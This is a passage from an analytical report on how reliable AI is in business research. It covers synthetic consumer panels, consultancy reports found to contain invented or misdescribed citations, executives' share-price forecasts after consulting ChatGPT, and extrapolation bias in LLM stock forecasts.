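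Maier and colleagues found this problem when they removed all demographic details from their prompts to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The panel's average rating across the 57 products still matched the real one, as did the spread of the product averages. The distribution of ratings within each survey was closer to the real one than it had been with demographics. But the panel's ranking of the products reached only 50% of the attainable correlation, down from 92%. The opposite happened when the researchers asked models directly for numerical ratings. The distributions were badly wrong, but the rankings still reached about 80% of the attainable correlation.

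Errors in subgroups can be large. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared synthetic answers about media use with a national survey. For the Gemini panel, the gap between the most overestimated and the most underestimated group was nearly 40 percentage points, even excluding teenagers, whose data were not comparable. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists earlier failures, including a study in which 48% of the estimated statistical relationships differed significantly from those in human data. About a third of the relationships that differed were in the opposite direction.

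A panel can also be right on average for the wrong reasons. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a set of validation tests, gives the example of a survey that correctly estimates people's average willingness to switch to electric cars but confuses financial incentives with access to a home charger. A company that relied on that survey might offer a discount to people who have nowhere to charge a car. These errors are harder to spot than an invented reference because none of them would show in a chart of average ratings.

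### Four tests with very different results

Morris and Leff found large errors when they compared the answers of synthetic respondents generated by GPT-5 with a September 2025 survey of 1,519 American adults about coffee. The share of synthetic respondents who chose a given answer differed from the real share by 19.8 percentage points on average. In the survey, 56% of respondents drank coffee at least once a day and 17% never did, compared with 91% and zero among the synthetic respondents. When asked to choose among six invented autumn drinks, 66% of synthetic respondents picked a smoky pumpkin latte. Real respondents split fairly evenly among four of the drinks, with a slight preference for drinks described as silky or creamy.

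Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a financial interest in this result. It also told GPT-5 to think very hard about how each trait should affect the answer, which may have encouraged stereotypes. When the researchers added each person's coffee habits to the prompt, the average error on the autumn drinks fell from 18 points to 11, a 39% reduction that the report misstates as 50%.

The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions got more moderate results with GPT-4o. In *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 461 Americans who regularly bought soft drinks and created an AI twin of each with the same demographic profile. The twins matched people's brand choices about 79% of the time, but favoured well-known brands even more than people did. Their ratings differed from people's by an average of 1.2 points on a 7-point scale, and were too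 positive and too similar to one another. Semantic similarity rating made the answers more varied, though still less varied than people's. Unlike Maier and colleagues, the institute kept only the most similar rating and discarded the probabilities of the others.

Kinzinger and Hartmann built AI twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. Twins using Google's Gemma 4 reached the highest accuracy, 78.8%, while those using Alibaba's Qwen 3 reached the highest correlation, 0.59. In one typical set-up, giving Qwen 3 a person's full record raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over a prompt with no personal data, far more than the 1.4-point gain in the Columbia study. None of the questions resembled the brand and product choices studied in consumer research.

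Bain reports the most favourable result. It built twins with Gemini 3.0 for a consumer technology company and used them to repeat an earlier conjoint study, a survey in which people choose between versions of a product so that analysts can work out how much each feature matters to them. Bain says the twins replicated about 90% of the study's key outcomes. It sells such projects, so it has an interest in favourable results, the opposite of Verasight's interest.

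| Subject | Model | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | GPT-5 | 19.8 points | Average gap between real and synthetic shares |
| Soft drinks | GPT-4o | 79% | Brand choices that matched the same person's |
| German household survey | Gemma 4 | 78.8% | Closeness to the same person's answers |
| German household survey | Qwen 3 | 0.59 | Correlation across people |
| Consumer technology | Gemini 3.0 | About 90% | Outcomes of an earlier study replicated |

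These figures can't be compared directly. An average gap of 19.8 points between shares doesn't mean that 80.2% of individual answers were right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Bain's 90% depends on which outcomes count as key and how close a result must be to count as a replication. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) compares synthetic and human answers in conjoint studies and measures agreement in four ways, including the share of effects that point in the right direction and the share that fall within the human results' margin of error. A synthetic panel could get the direction of most effects right even if few of them fell within that margin.

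Researchers can also report the same result in ways that look very different. Park and colleagues' best twins matched 72.8% of people's answers, which is 92% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The demographic personas would score 76% on the same relative scale, even though they did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.

The two studies also used different kinds of test questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann randomly split one survey into questions for building the twins and questions for testing them, so related questions about work or housing could end up in both sets. The Columbia twins had to answer questions from new studies. A firm with a new product is closer to Columbia's situation, so the accuracy in the German study may overstate what it can expect.

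### Back-tests, mixed samples and early screening

Bain back-tested its twins, asking them questions that real people had already answered and comparing the results. It kept the earlier conjoint study out of the data it gave the twins. A back-test like this can reveal that a synthetic panel is wrong about existing products, but only if the firm also checks the spread, the subgroups and the ranking.

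Testing a synthetic panel against a survey also requires a simple benchmark, such as the national figures. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found that when a panel had to estimate results that had no published table, it did no better than repeating the national figures. A firm that compared the panel only with the survey might have concluded that it was simulating people.

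Back-tests can also overstate a model's accuracy if the answer was in its training data. The Columbia twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. The results of a private survey are less likely to be in the training data. But if the product has since gone on sale, the data may include customer reviews, which don't exist for a product that nobody has tried.

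Even a perfect match with a survey shows only that an AI panel reproduces what people say they would buy. Research World's *Why Your AI Persona is Lying to You*, by Adriana Rocha, the founder of an AI company, describes a comparison of AI models' predictions with two years of grocery purchases by American households. The simulated shoppers switched brands to save money even when the prompt said that a household always bought the same one. Removing personality scores from the prompts and leaving only purchase data improved the predictions by 17% to 160%, depending on the model. *TwinStore* (2026), which puts synthetic shoppers in a virtual shop, also uses real purchases as its benchmark. So far it has tested only how purchases move between products within a shopping trip, so it would miss any increase in the number of trips caused by a new product.

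Mixed samples, which combine synthetic answers with a smaller number of real ones, help most when real respondents are scarce. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite research in which this approach reduced the human data needed for two conjoint studies by 25% to 80%. In the Korean study, a synthetic panel corrected with human answers was more accurate than a small human survey alone. The Gemini panel lost this advantage once the human survey reached 860 people, and sooner when the researchers analysed the human answers with a better statistical method.

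The correction can miss errors in subgroups. Panel B in the curry example already has the right average, so correcting the average would change nothing. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* reports corrections that improved the overall result but worsened the results for demographic groups. It concludes that a firm needs human answers to the question it wants to ask. For a new product, that means showing it to real people. If a panel rated a company's last five soups 0.3 points too high, subtracting 0.3 may work for a sixth soup but not for a meal made with laboratory-grown meat, because a model's bias in favor of technology could make that error much larger.

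The most common advice is to use synthetic panels only for early screening. Maier and colleagues, Kaiser and colleagues and Bain all recommend some version of this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes the panels as suitable for exploring ideas and testing the wording of questions, but not as substitutes for individuals. Rocha suggests using them to narrow 100 concepts to 10, then testing those 10 on real consumers and launching the best three.

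This is a sensible use when the ideas would otherwise go untested. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins' average answers were about as accurate as a survey of ten people, which is poor for a launch decision but may be better than a manager's guess. A panel will probably do worse in categories that people rarely discuss online. Maier and colleagues think their method worked for oral care because the models' training data included plenty of consumer discussion of it, and they warn that the method won't produce valid preferences where such discussion is missing.

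Testing the AI panel's top picks on real consumers catches weak concepts that the panel ranked highly, but misses good ones that it ranked too low to be tested. Suppose 10 of the 100 concepts would sell well and the panel puts six of them in its top 10. The human test removes the four weak concepts, the launches succeed and the process looks reliable, but nobody learns about the four good concepts that the panel rejected. A company can estimate this loss by adding some randomly chosen rejects to the human test. If they do about as well as the panel's top picks, the screening is no better than random selection.

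## Consultancy reports with invented sources

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and journalists found nonexistent or misdescribed sources in publications from five large consultancies: Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture. Governments had paid for two of the reports. Most of the others were free publications that promoted the firms' expertise to possible clients. Invented sources should be much easier to catch than flaws in a synthetic panel, because anyone can search for a title, while a company can properly test a panel only by surveying real people.

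### Deloitte's two government reports

In July 2025, the Australian government published a Deloitte report on its system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Fortune (2025) put the price at US$290,000. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book attributed to his colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, and knew at once that no such book existed. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. According to Scroll.in, the *Australian Financial Review* reported the problems in August. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, found more than 30 problems among the 141 citations, including 19 hallucinations.

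Deloitte replaced the report in early October and disclosed in the new version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that gives companies access to OpenAI's models. It also refunded A$98,000, roughly a fifth of its fee, but maintained that the changes didn't affect its findings or recommendations. Rudge noticed that Deloitte had replaced each invented reference with several real ones. Techsoma Africa reports that he took this to mean the original claims had never been based on any particular source. Both could be right if Deloitte reached its findings by examining the welfare system itself, but then the references made those findings look better supported by research than they were.

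The second case came to light in November 2025. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 526-page health staffing plan that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had bought for nearly C$1.6 million. The *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited papers that did not exist. One citation listed the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy with six co-authors, only three of whom she had ever worked with. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and promised to correct a small number of citations. It said it had used AI selectively to support some of the citations, not to write the report.

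The Canadian errors are potentially more serious, because Deloitte used invented papers in cost-effectiveness analyses. Suppose a C$8,000 retention bonus looks worthwhile because of an estimated saving of C$10,000 per nurse, based on an invented paper. If the saving in real studies is C$6,000, the province should not pay the bonus, and correcting the footnote would not help unless someone also redid the calculation.

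### EY's loyalty report

GPTZero then built an automated search for invented citations in the public reports of large consultancies. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes an early result from a 44-page EY Canada report, published in late 2025, on fraud in loyalty schemes such as air miles. EY credited the report to two partners and a senior manager. According to the business magazine Raconteur, 16 of its 27 citations were to nonexistent sources and another four might not exist online.

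Some of the errors were visible without checking the sources. EY valued the world's loyalty points at US$200 billion in one place and unredeemed points alone at the same figure in another, although it also estimated that only 30–50% of points go unused. If US$200 billion of points were unredeemed, the total would be US$400–667 billion. EY cited an invented Forbes article for the first claim and an invented McKinsey report for the second. EY Canada withdrew the report in May 2026 and told Information Age that it was reviewing how the report came to be published.

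### KPMG's 45 citations

KPMG's case is harder to judge because most of its sources probably existed. Its October 2025 report on customer experience described how named companies use agentic AI, which is software that can carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. All 45 citations were for these case studies.

GPTZero accepted five citations as accurate, although three had a minor error in the year or author. Another 28 resembled a real source but had altered titles or other wrong details. For example, KPMG credited the clothing chain Uniqlo with a piece on "AI in Retail Ecosystems", when the likely source was a trade website's article about Uniqlo with a different title. The remaining 12 were too vague to match confidently to any source.

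GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims. Its two sets of verdicts combine as follows:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

If KPMG had corrected all 28 altered citations, 14 claims would still have lacked support from their sources. Eleven of the altered citations led to a source that did support the claim, so a garbled title did not reliably show whether a claim was sound.

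These errors need different checks. If a source is invented, a search for the title finds nothing. If the title is garbled, a search usually finds something close, and the reviewer has to decide whether it is the intended source. The hardest error to catch is a real source that doesn't support the claim, because the link works and the subject looks right. The reviewer has to read the source and compare it with the exact wording of the claim. Searching the source for keywords can mislead. KPMG cited a Microsoft article as evidence that the Dutch telecoms company KPN uses AI agents, but the "agents" in the article are people.

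Other case studies had similar problems. KPMG described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents to analyse data in real time. The closest source, a press release about an investment by Verbund's venture capital unit in a Swedish start-up, doesn't mention AI agents. KPMG also claimed that the railway company JR East uses agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, but cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. KPMG described Sara, an assistant at the airline Emirates, as a mobile chatbot that can change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot that can't change bookings.

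The Emirates claim is wrong, but the Verbund and JR East claims are only unsupported, because either company might use AI agents that its press release doesn't mention. Some of GPTZero's verdicts are also debatable. It marked one source as only partly supporting a claim about Mercedes-Benz because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source. That reason has nothing to do with what the source contains. In another case, the footnote seemed to have been placed two paragraphs too late, which is an easy mistake for a person to make.

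One supposed contradiction may be only a difference in wording. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives rank AI as "their top investment priority". In its survey of chief executives, published the same month, 71% called AI "a top investment priority". More people will name something as one of their top priorities than as their first, so both figures could be right.

KPMG withdrew the report after GPTZero published its findings in June 2026. In City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, a spokesperson said that the firm expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, which include having people validate content and verify sources. Those checks should have caught the errors, so either nobody did them or they were too superficial.

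### PwC and Accenture

In July 2026, GPTZero reported on four PwC Middle East publications. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes them as designed to win consulting work. Only four citations met GPTZero's strict definition of a hallucination, including one to an article on Riyadh's air quality that does not appear in the journal PwC named. Unsupported claims were the bigger problem. For example, PwC cited the International Energy Agency for a figure of 13 million public charging points in China, but the agency's report gives 3.58 million. GPTZero suspects the larger number came from a count of electric cars.

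PwC also wrote that government bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using "Citizen Pulse", its method for analysing public feedback. None of the pages it cited mentions the method. PwC did run surveys under that name in Australia between 2018 and 2023, but GPTZero found no public evidence that the four governments used the system PwC described. PwC replied that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", as quoted in eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026).

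In November, GPTZero flagged 31 citations across three papers linked to Accenture. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) has a misleading headline, as the article itself explains, because GPTZero's criteria include real publications cited with the wrong title, date or author. Fifteen of the flagged citations were among the 89 in a policy paper on African agriculture that Accenture had produced with IE University in Spain. The other 16 were in two research papers by Accenture staff, which were not official company publications. The agriculture paper credited AI with detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, but according to GPTZero the cited study was about cocoa in Africa.

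| Publication | Time online before errors became public | Firm's response | Did the firm confirm AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | About a month | Correction and partial refund | Yes |
| Deloitte, Canada | About six months | Promised corrections | Yes, for some citations |
| EY Canada | About half a year | Withdrawal | No |
| KPMG | Over seven months | Withdrawal | No |
| PwC Middle East | Up to 21 months | Updated citations | No |
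| Accenture and IE University | At least ten months | Promised corrections | No, it blamed human error |

### What the checks can prove

GPTZero sells the software it used in these investigations, so it benefits from the scandals it uncovers. However, anyone can check its citation findings by looking for the McKinsey report or opening the JR East press release. The *Financial Times* verified the findings on KPMG, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, and those on PwC, according to Constantin's *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (2026).

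GPTZero's scores for AI-written text are much weaker evidence. The company called the EY report "72% AI-generated" in a press release, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. For one PwC report, GPTZero put the chance that the whole text was machine-written at 84%, and at 100% when it left out the references and other end matter. Outsiders can run the software again, but they can't check whether the score is right without knowing how the staff wrote the report.

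Proving a citation error doesn't establish its cause. Adam Marcus and Ivan Oransky, who run the website Retraction Watch, found a nonexistent chapter under their own names in another KPMG publication. They checked about 20 of its other references, which all existed, and could not tell where the error had come from. Citation software also produces errors, and authors copy faulty references from one another. The nonexistent McKinsey report that EY cited had appeared under the same title in a financial technology blog six months earlier. Either an LLM or an EY employee may have picked it up there.

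GPTZero's better argument is the pattern of errors, since people rarely paraphrase the titles of nearly all their sources or repeatedly name a company as the author of an article about it, as KPMG's report did. The argument is weaker for one of the Accenture researchers' papers, in which GPTZero flagged only 7 of 102 citations. One PwC link still carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, which is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find that source, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report. Accenture told the *Financial Times* that it had found "no evidence" of AI hallucinations and declined to explain how it reached that conclusion. Only the two Deloitte cases are therefore confirmed examples of staff passing on an AI's errors, while the others are probable to varying degrees.

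The investigations also don't show how common such errors are, because GPTZero wrote only about reports its search had flagged. As a rough comparison from academic publishing, Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero analysed more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found hallucinated citations in at least 53, or about 1%. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers, so specialists miss these errors too, perhaps because they concentrate on the argument and trust the references.

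### From a blog to a client's budget

After EY repeated the blog's reference to the invented McKinsey report, the *Canberra Times* cited EY's report in an article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. GPTZero also found ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeating false material from EY's report. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated claims from KPMG's report.

An airline manager might ask a chatbot how much unused loyalty points are worth, get EY's figure of US$200 billion and use it to justify a fraud prevention budget. Opening the link would seem to confirm the figure, because it leads to a real report by partners at a well-known firm. To discover the problem, the manager would have to look for the McKinsey report behind EY's figure. Searching for confirmation could mislead the manager further, because the blog and EY's report look like independent sources but cite the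 same nonexistent report.

The published accounts don't identify any client that lost money by acting on one of these claims. That may be because few clients make decisions based on free marketing reports, or because nobody traces bad decisions back to a false source. The clearest financial loss was Deloitte's refund. The Australian and Canadian governments also paid for work that was less reliable than it looked, but neither case shows that a false source changed a policy.

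### Refunds, withdrawals and better checks

A refund compensates the client but does not help other readers. Withdrawal stops people from downloading the report, but not from reading the newspaper articles and chatbot answers that repeat it. It also leaves earlier readers without a list of the errors. A correction can provide one, but Deloitte's revised Australian report appeared online with little publicity, so people who had the July version might not have known to replace it. Disclosing AI use at the start would at least warn readers to check the sources, but Deloitte disclosed it only after others had found the errors.

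Checking the Australian report's sources before publication would have cost little compared with the US$290,000 contract. Confirming that all 141 existed would have taken about 12 hours at five minutes each, and reading the relevant passages would have taken 47 hours at 20 minutes each. Software can shorten the search for invented sources. GPTZero says that its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but also flags many sound ones, because it flags anything it can't verify online. If it caught all 19 hallucinations in the Australian report and wrongly flagged a fifth of the other citations, staff would have about 43 to look up instead of 141. They would still have to read the sources to find unsupported claims.

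The firms have announced few specific changes. EY and KPMG said they were reviewing what had happened, PwC pointed to its existing quality controls, and IE University promised stronger safeguards without describing them. McKinsey, which was not involved in these incidents, has gone further. In *Detecting AI Mistakes Before They Reach the Client*, Rossignol and Luo describe a project with the firm to combine human review with automatic hallucination detection. In their example, a checker can compare the AI's statements with a company's revenue growth and profit margin as given in a source document. Such a comparison could catch the wrong number of Chinese charging points, which a search for the report's title would miss.

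## Executives who asked ChatGPT about a share price

Unlike a reference, a share-price forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), published in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2025, reports an experiment on such forecasts with nearly 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) puts the number of participants at over 300.

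Each participant looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Nvidia makes chips for AI, and its share price had risen steeply. The researchers then randomly chose some participants to discuss the share with colleagues in small groups, and told the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

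| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy a month later | Worse than the first forecast | Better than the first forecast |

The researchers treat decimals as a sign of overconfidence, because a forecast of $131.40 implies more precision than one of $130. This measure is weak, since some executives may have copied the decimals from ChatGPT's answer, and a group of people is likely to settle on a round number.

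The researchers suggest that the version of ChatGPT used, which lacked live market data, projected Nvidia's past rise into the future. Its detailed, confident answers may have impressed the executives and made them feel better informed than they were. ChatGPT also lacks the unease a person may feel about a price that has climbed so far. In the discussion groups, people heard other views and may have toned down bold forecasts to avoid looking naive. These guesses are reasonable, but the experiment compared only two kinds of consultation, so it can't show which of these factors mattered.

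### One share and one month

The researchers assigned people at random, so the $7.31 gap between the two groups' revisions is good evidence that the kind of consultation changed their forecasts. It is less clear how much of the gap came from ChatGPT, because everyone consulted either ChatGPT or colleagues, and people who forecast twice may change their minds without consulting anyone. If participants left alone would have lowered their forecasts by $2.20, as the group that talked to colleagues did, then ChatGPT accounts for the whole gap. If they would have raised them by $5.11, as the ChatGPT group did, then ChatGPT made no difference.

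The result on accuracy is much weaker because it depends on one share price on one day. If both groups had first forecast $130 on average, the ChatGPT group would have moved to $135.11 and the discussion group to $127.80.

| Price a month later | Error of the first forecast | Error after ChatGPT | Error after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $10 | $15.11 | $7.80 |
| $130 | $0 | $5.11 | $2.20 |
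| $140 | $10 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

Raising a forecast by *d* dollars brings it closer to the outcome only if the price ends more than *d*/2 above the original forecast. In this example, the ChatGPT group's revision helps if the price ends above about $132.56, and the discussion group's helps if it ends below $128.90. The published results are consistent with a closing price below the first forecasts. Had Nvidia risen further, the same conversations could have led to a published finding that executives forecast better with ChatGPT. More participants would have made the estimates of the two revisions more precise, but all of their forecasts would still have been compared with the same closing price.

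The executives who consulted ChatGPT relied on it too much if reliance is judged by outcome, since their own first forecasts were better. But Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance this way applies here. Researchers would need evidence that ChatGPT's forecasts are usually worse than the executives' own to show that consulting it was a bad strategy.

### Why an LLM's forecast may be too high

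Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's share forecasts in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, using 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten shares by their expected return over the next week. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the previous 12 weeks of returns for the same shares, without names or dates, and asked it for a ranking.

Both people and GPT-4o ranked shares higher if they had recently risen. The latest week's return counted more than ten times as much as the previous week's in GPT-4o's rankings, and about three times as much in people's. Returns tended to reverse slightly from one week to the next, so this pushed both sets of rankings in the wrong direction. People reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, whereas recent gains had the greater effect on GPT-4o. That would fit the Nvidia result, in which executives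 lowered their forecasts after talking to colleagues and raised them after consulting ChatGPT.

GPT-4o's forecasts were also too high on average. Researchers gave the model up to ten years of a share's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's, for 485 combinations of share and month between 1926 and 2023. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with a historical average of 1.38% and an actual return of 1.12%. The gap between forecast and actual returns could be due to chance in a sample of this size (*p* = 0.11), but an earlier run with 10,000 prompts found a clear difference. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the answer was 4.11%, which would grow an investment about 125-fold over that period.

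The researchers also asked GPT-4o for a range with an 80% chance of containing the next month's return, but its ranges contained the return only 69% of the time. The historical data with the top and bottom tenths cut off would have given a range that contained it 78% of the time. GPT-4o's ranges were overconfident, but executives may do far worse. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of chief financial officers whose 80% ranges for the stock market contained the outcome only 36% of the time. Although GPT-4o's forecasts were too high on average, most of its misses were returns above the top of its range, so it understated the chance of a very large gain.

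GPT-4o's forecasts also depended on the format of the data. The researchers showed it either a line chart of prices or a bar chart of monthly returns for the same shares and months. Its forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher with the return charts than with the price charts. The price-chart forecasts were below the historical average, whereas people in an earlier study were more optimistic when shown price charts. This complicates the explanation of the Nvidia experiment, because ChatGPT might have given a cautious forecast to an executive who uploaded the price chart and an optimistic one to an executive who typed in recent returns.

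Extrapolation could still account for a revision of about $5. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to forecast monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. When a share's latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher, or about $5 on a $130 share. The general optimism that Chen and colleagues measured, 0.6 points above the historical average, would add less than $1. Because Gao, Jiang and Yan tested Qwen3-32B rather than ChatGPT, their result shows only that the explanation is plausible.

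Another possible cause is that the model missed bad news. Boing Boing's *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks* describes a Harvard Business School study of about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than those of DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, and its errors were 13% larger. The reported explanation is that ChatGPT's training data included little of the Chinese media's negative coverage. A model without live data could similarly miss recent bad news about Nvidia.

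LLMs can still be useful for forecasting. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT models successfully predicted daily returns from news headlines. The weakness they found is in forecasts based on past returns. An adviser who used such forecasts for a whole portfolio could buy too many recent winners.

### Newer models and better prompts

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from four companies on 16 questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. In the January 2026 version, newer and larger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. On questions about preferences, such as how to weigh a possible loss against a gain, newer and larger models gave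 more human-like and less rational answers.

The researchers also showed six of the models charts of random series and asked for the next values. The smaller models, including GPT-4o, overestimated how long a movement would last. The larger ones were nearly unbiased one step ahead but made the same mistake five steps ahead. Chen and colleagues' results might therefore partly reflect their choice of GPT-4o, although they found about as much extrapolation when they repeated their stock-market test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are now out of date, and the size of the bias in current ones could be quite different.

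An obvious remedy is to tell the model to avoid the bias. Chen and colleagues tried this with monthly stock-market returns, and Gao and colleagues tried it with individual shares. Both teams measured how much the latest month's return affected the forecast, but they used different scales.

| Model and change | Effect of latest month before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to apply a suitable model | 9.17 | 7.61 | −17% |
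| GPT-4o, given research on extrapolation | 9.17 | 6.21 | −32% |
| Qwen3-32B, told it is a rational investor | 0.394 | 0.430 | +9% |
| Qwen3-32B, warned about extrapolation | 0.394 | 0.234 | −41% |
| Qwen3-32B, retrained on past returns | 0.394 | −0.120 | Reversed |

Specific warnings helped more than general ones but left most of the bias in place. When asked, GPT-4o could list extrapolation among investors' common mistakes, but it still extrapolated. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to act as rational investors increased rational answers by only 3–4%. But when they added a summary of research on human mistakes about risk and told the models to avoid those mistakes, rational answers to three related questions fell by about 29%.

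Clifton Green, one of Chen's co-authors, argues that effective correction requires changing the model itself, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*. Gao and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, which means training it further on examples of the desired answer. They used share returns from 2001 to 2011 for the training and tested the model on returns from 2016 to 2024. The fine-tuned model forecast lower returns for shares that had just risen, in line with the reversals in the training data. The training cost a few hundred dollars, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which an executive using ChatGPT doesn't have.

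### Colleagues as a check

Talking to colleagues can improve forecasts even if nobody knows anything new about the share. Suppose two managers forecast $120 and $150, and the price turns out to be $130. Their errors are $10 and $20, or $15 on average. If they compromise on $135, both are wrong by $5. The error of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts, whichever way the price moves. By contrast, the caution that the researchers noticed in the discussion groups helps only when the price turns out lower than expected.

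Averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones. If every forecast contains the same error *b*, plus an independent individual error with standard deviation *σ*, the typical (root-mean-square) error of an average of *n* forecasts is

√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Suppose the forecasts' shared error, *b*, is $5 and the standard deviation of their independent errors, *σ*, is $10. One forecast then has a typical error of $11.20 and an average of five has one of $6.70, but averaging more forecasts can't bring it below $5. If five executives all ask ChatGPT and it makes each of them $5 too optimistic, a compromise between their forecasts will still be $5 too high. A second LLM may not help much either, since GPT-4o's stock-market forecasts in Chen and colleagues' tests correlated at 0.67 to 0.74 with those of three other models.

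Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with discussion. As Çelebi describes it, the AI makes a preliminary assessment and then the team debates. This is sensible advice, but the experiment didn't test it, because nobody in the ChatGPT group could talk to colleagues. A debate might expose a forecast that merely extends the recent trend, but the team might also start from ChatGPT's number and stay close to it. A firm can reduce that risk by having everyone write down a forecast before anyone consults the AI, as the participants in the experiment did.

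### What a better test would need

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a paper from Spain's securities regulator, shows how to test forecasts on many shares over several periods. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. They then calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

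| Type of request | Average monthly return above the index | Shares correctly predicted to beat or trail the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed instructions and human review | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The return from the simple question was indistinguishable from zero. With detailed instructions, the returns were statistically significant for Gemini and Perplexity but not for the other two. Human reviewers corrected mistakes such as using the accounts of Amadeus Fire instead of those of Amadeus, the Spanish travel technology firm. Their review raised returns but not the share of correct predictions. Reviewers could finish after the first trading day, so although they had to rely on earlier information, they may have known how prices had begun to move.

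This study measured the chatbots' output but not its effect on people who consult them. A better version of the Nvidia experiment would randomly assign executives to consult nobody, colleagues, ChatGPT, or ChatGPT and then colleagues. The researchers would record ChatGPT's forecasts to see how far the executives moved towards them, and ask the executives for 80% ranges instead of counting decimals. They would also compare every group's forecasts with a simple benchmark, such as assuming that the price won't change.

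The experiment would need to run for many months, because shares tend to rise and fall together. If the outcomes for *n* shares in one month have an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.3, 35 shares would provide about as much information as three independent outcomes, and 1,000 shares would provide less than four would. Ten separate months with 35 shares would provide as much as about 31 independent outcomes, compared with one in the Nvidia experiment.

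## AI portfolio recommendations that ignore most of the client's situation

An LLM that assesses share prices without bias could still recommend the wrong portfolio, because the right one also depends on the client. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested how four OpenAI models used the facts in a client's profile. The amount the models put into shares depended mostly on how much risk the client claimed to be willing to take. Ross and Lo call it heuristic collapse when advice appears to use the whole profile but depends on one or two facts in it.

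Another team simulated people who followed an LLM's advice all their lives and found that most would save and invest better than they do now. Both findings can be right, because the first is about how well the advice fits each client and the second is about whether it improves on what people do now.

### What makes a recommendation suitable

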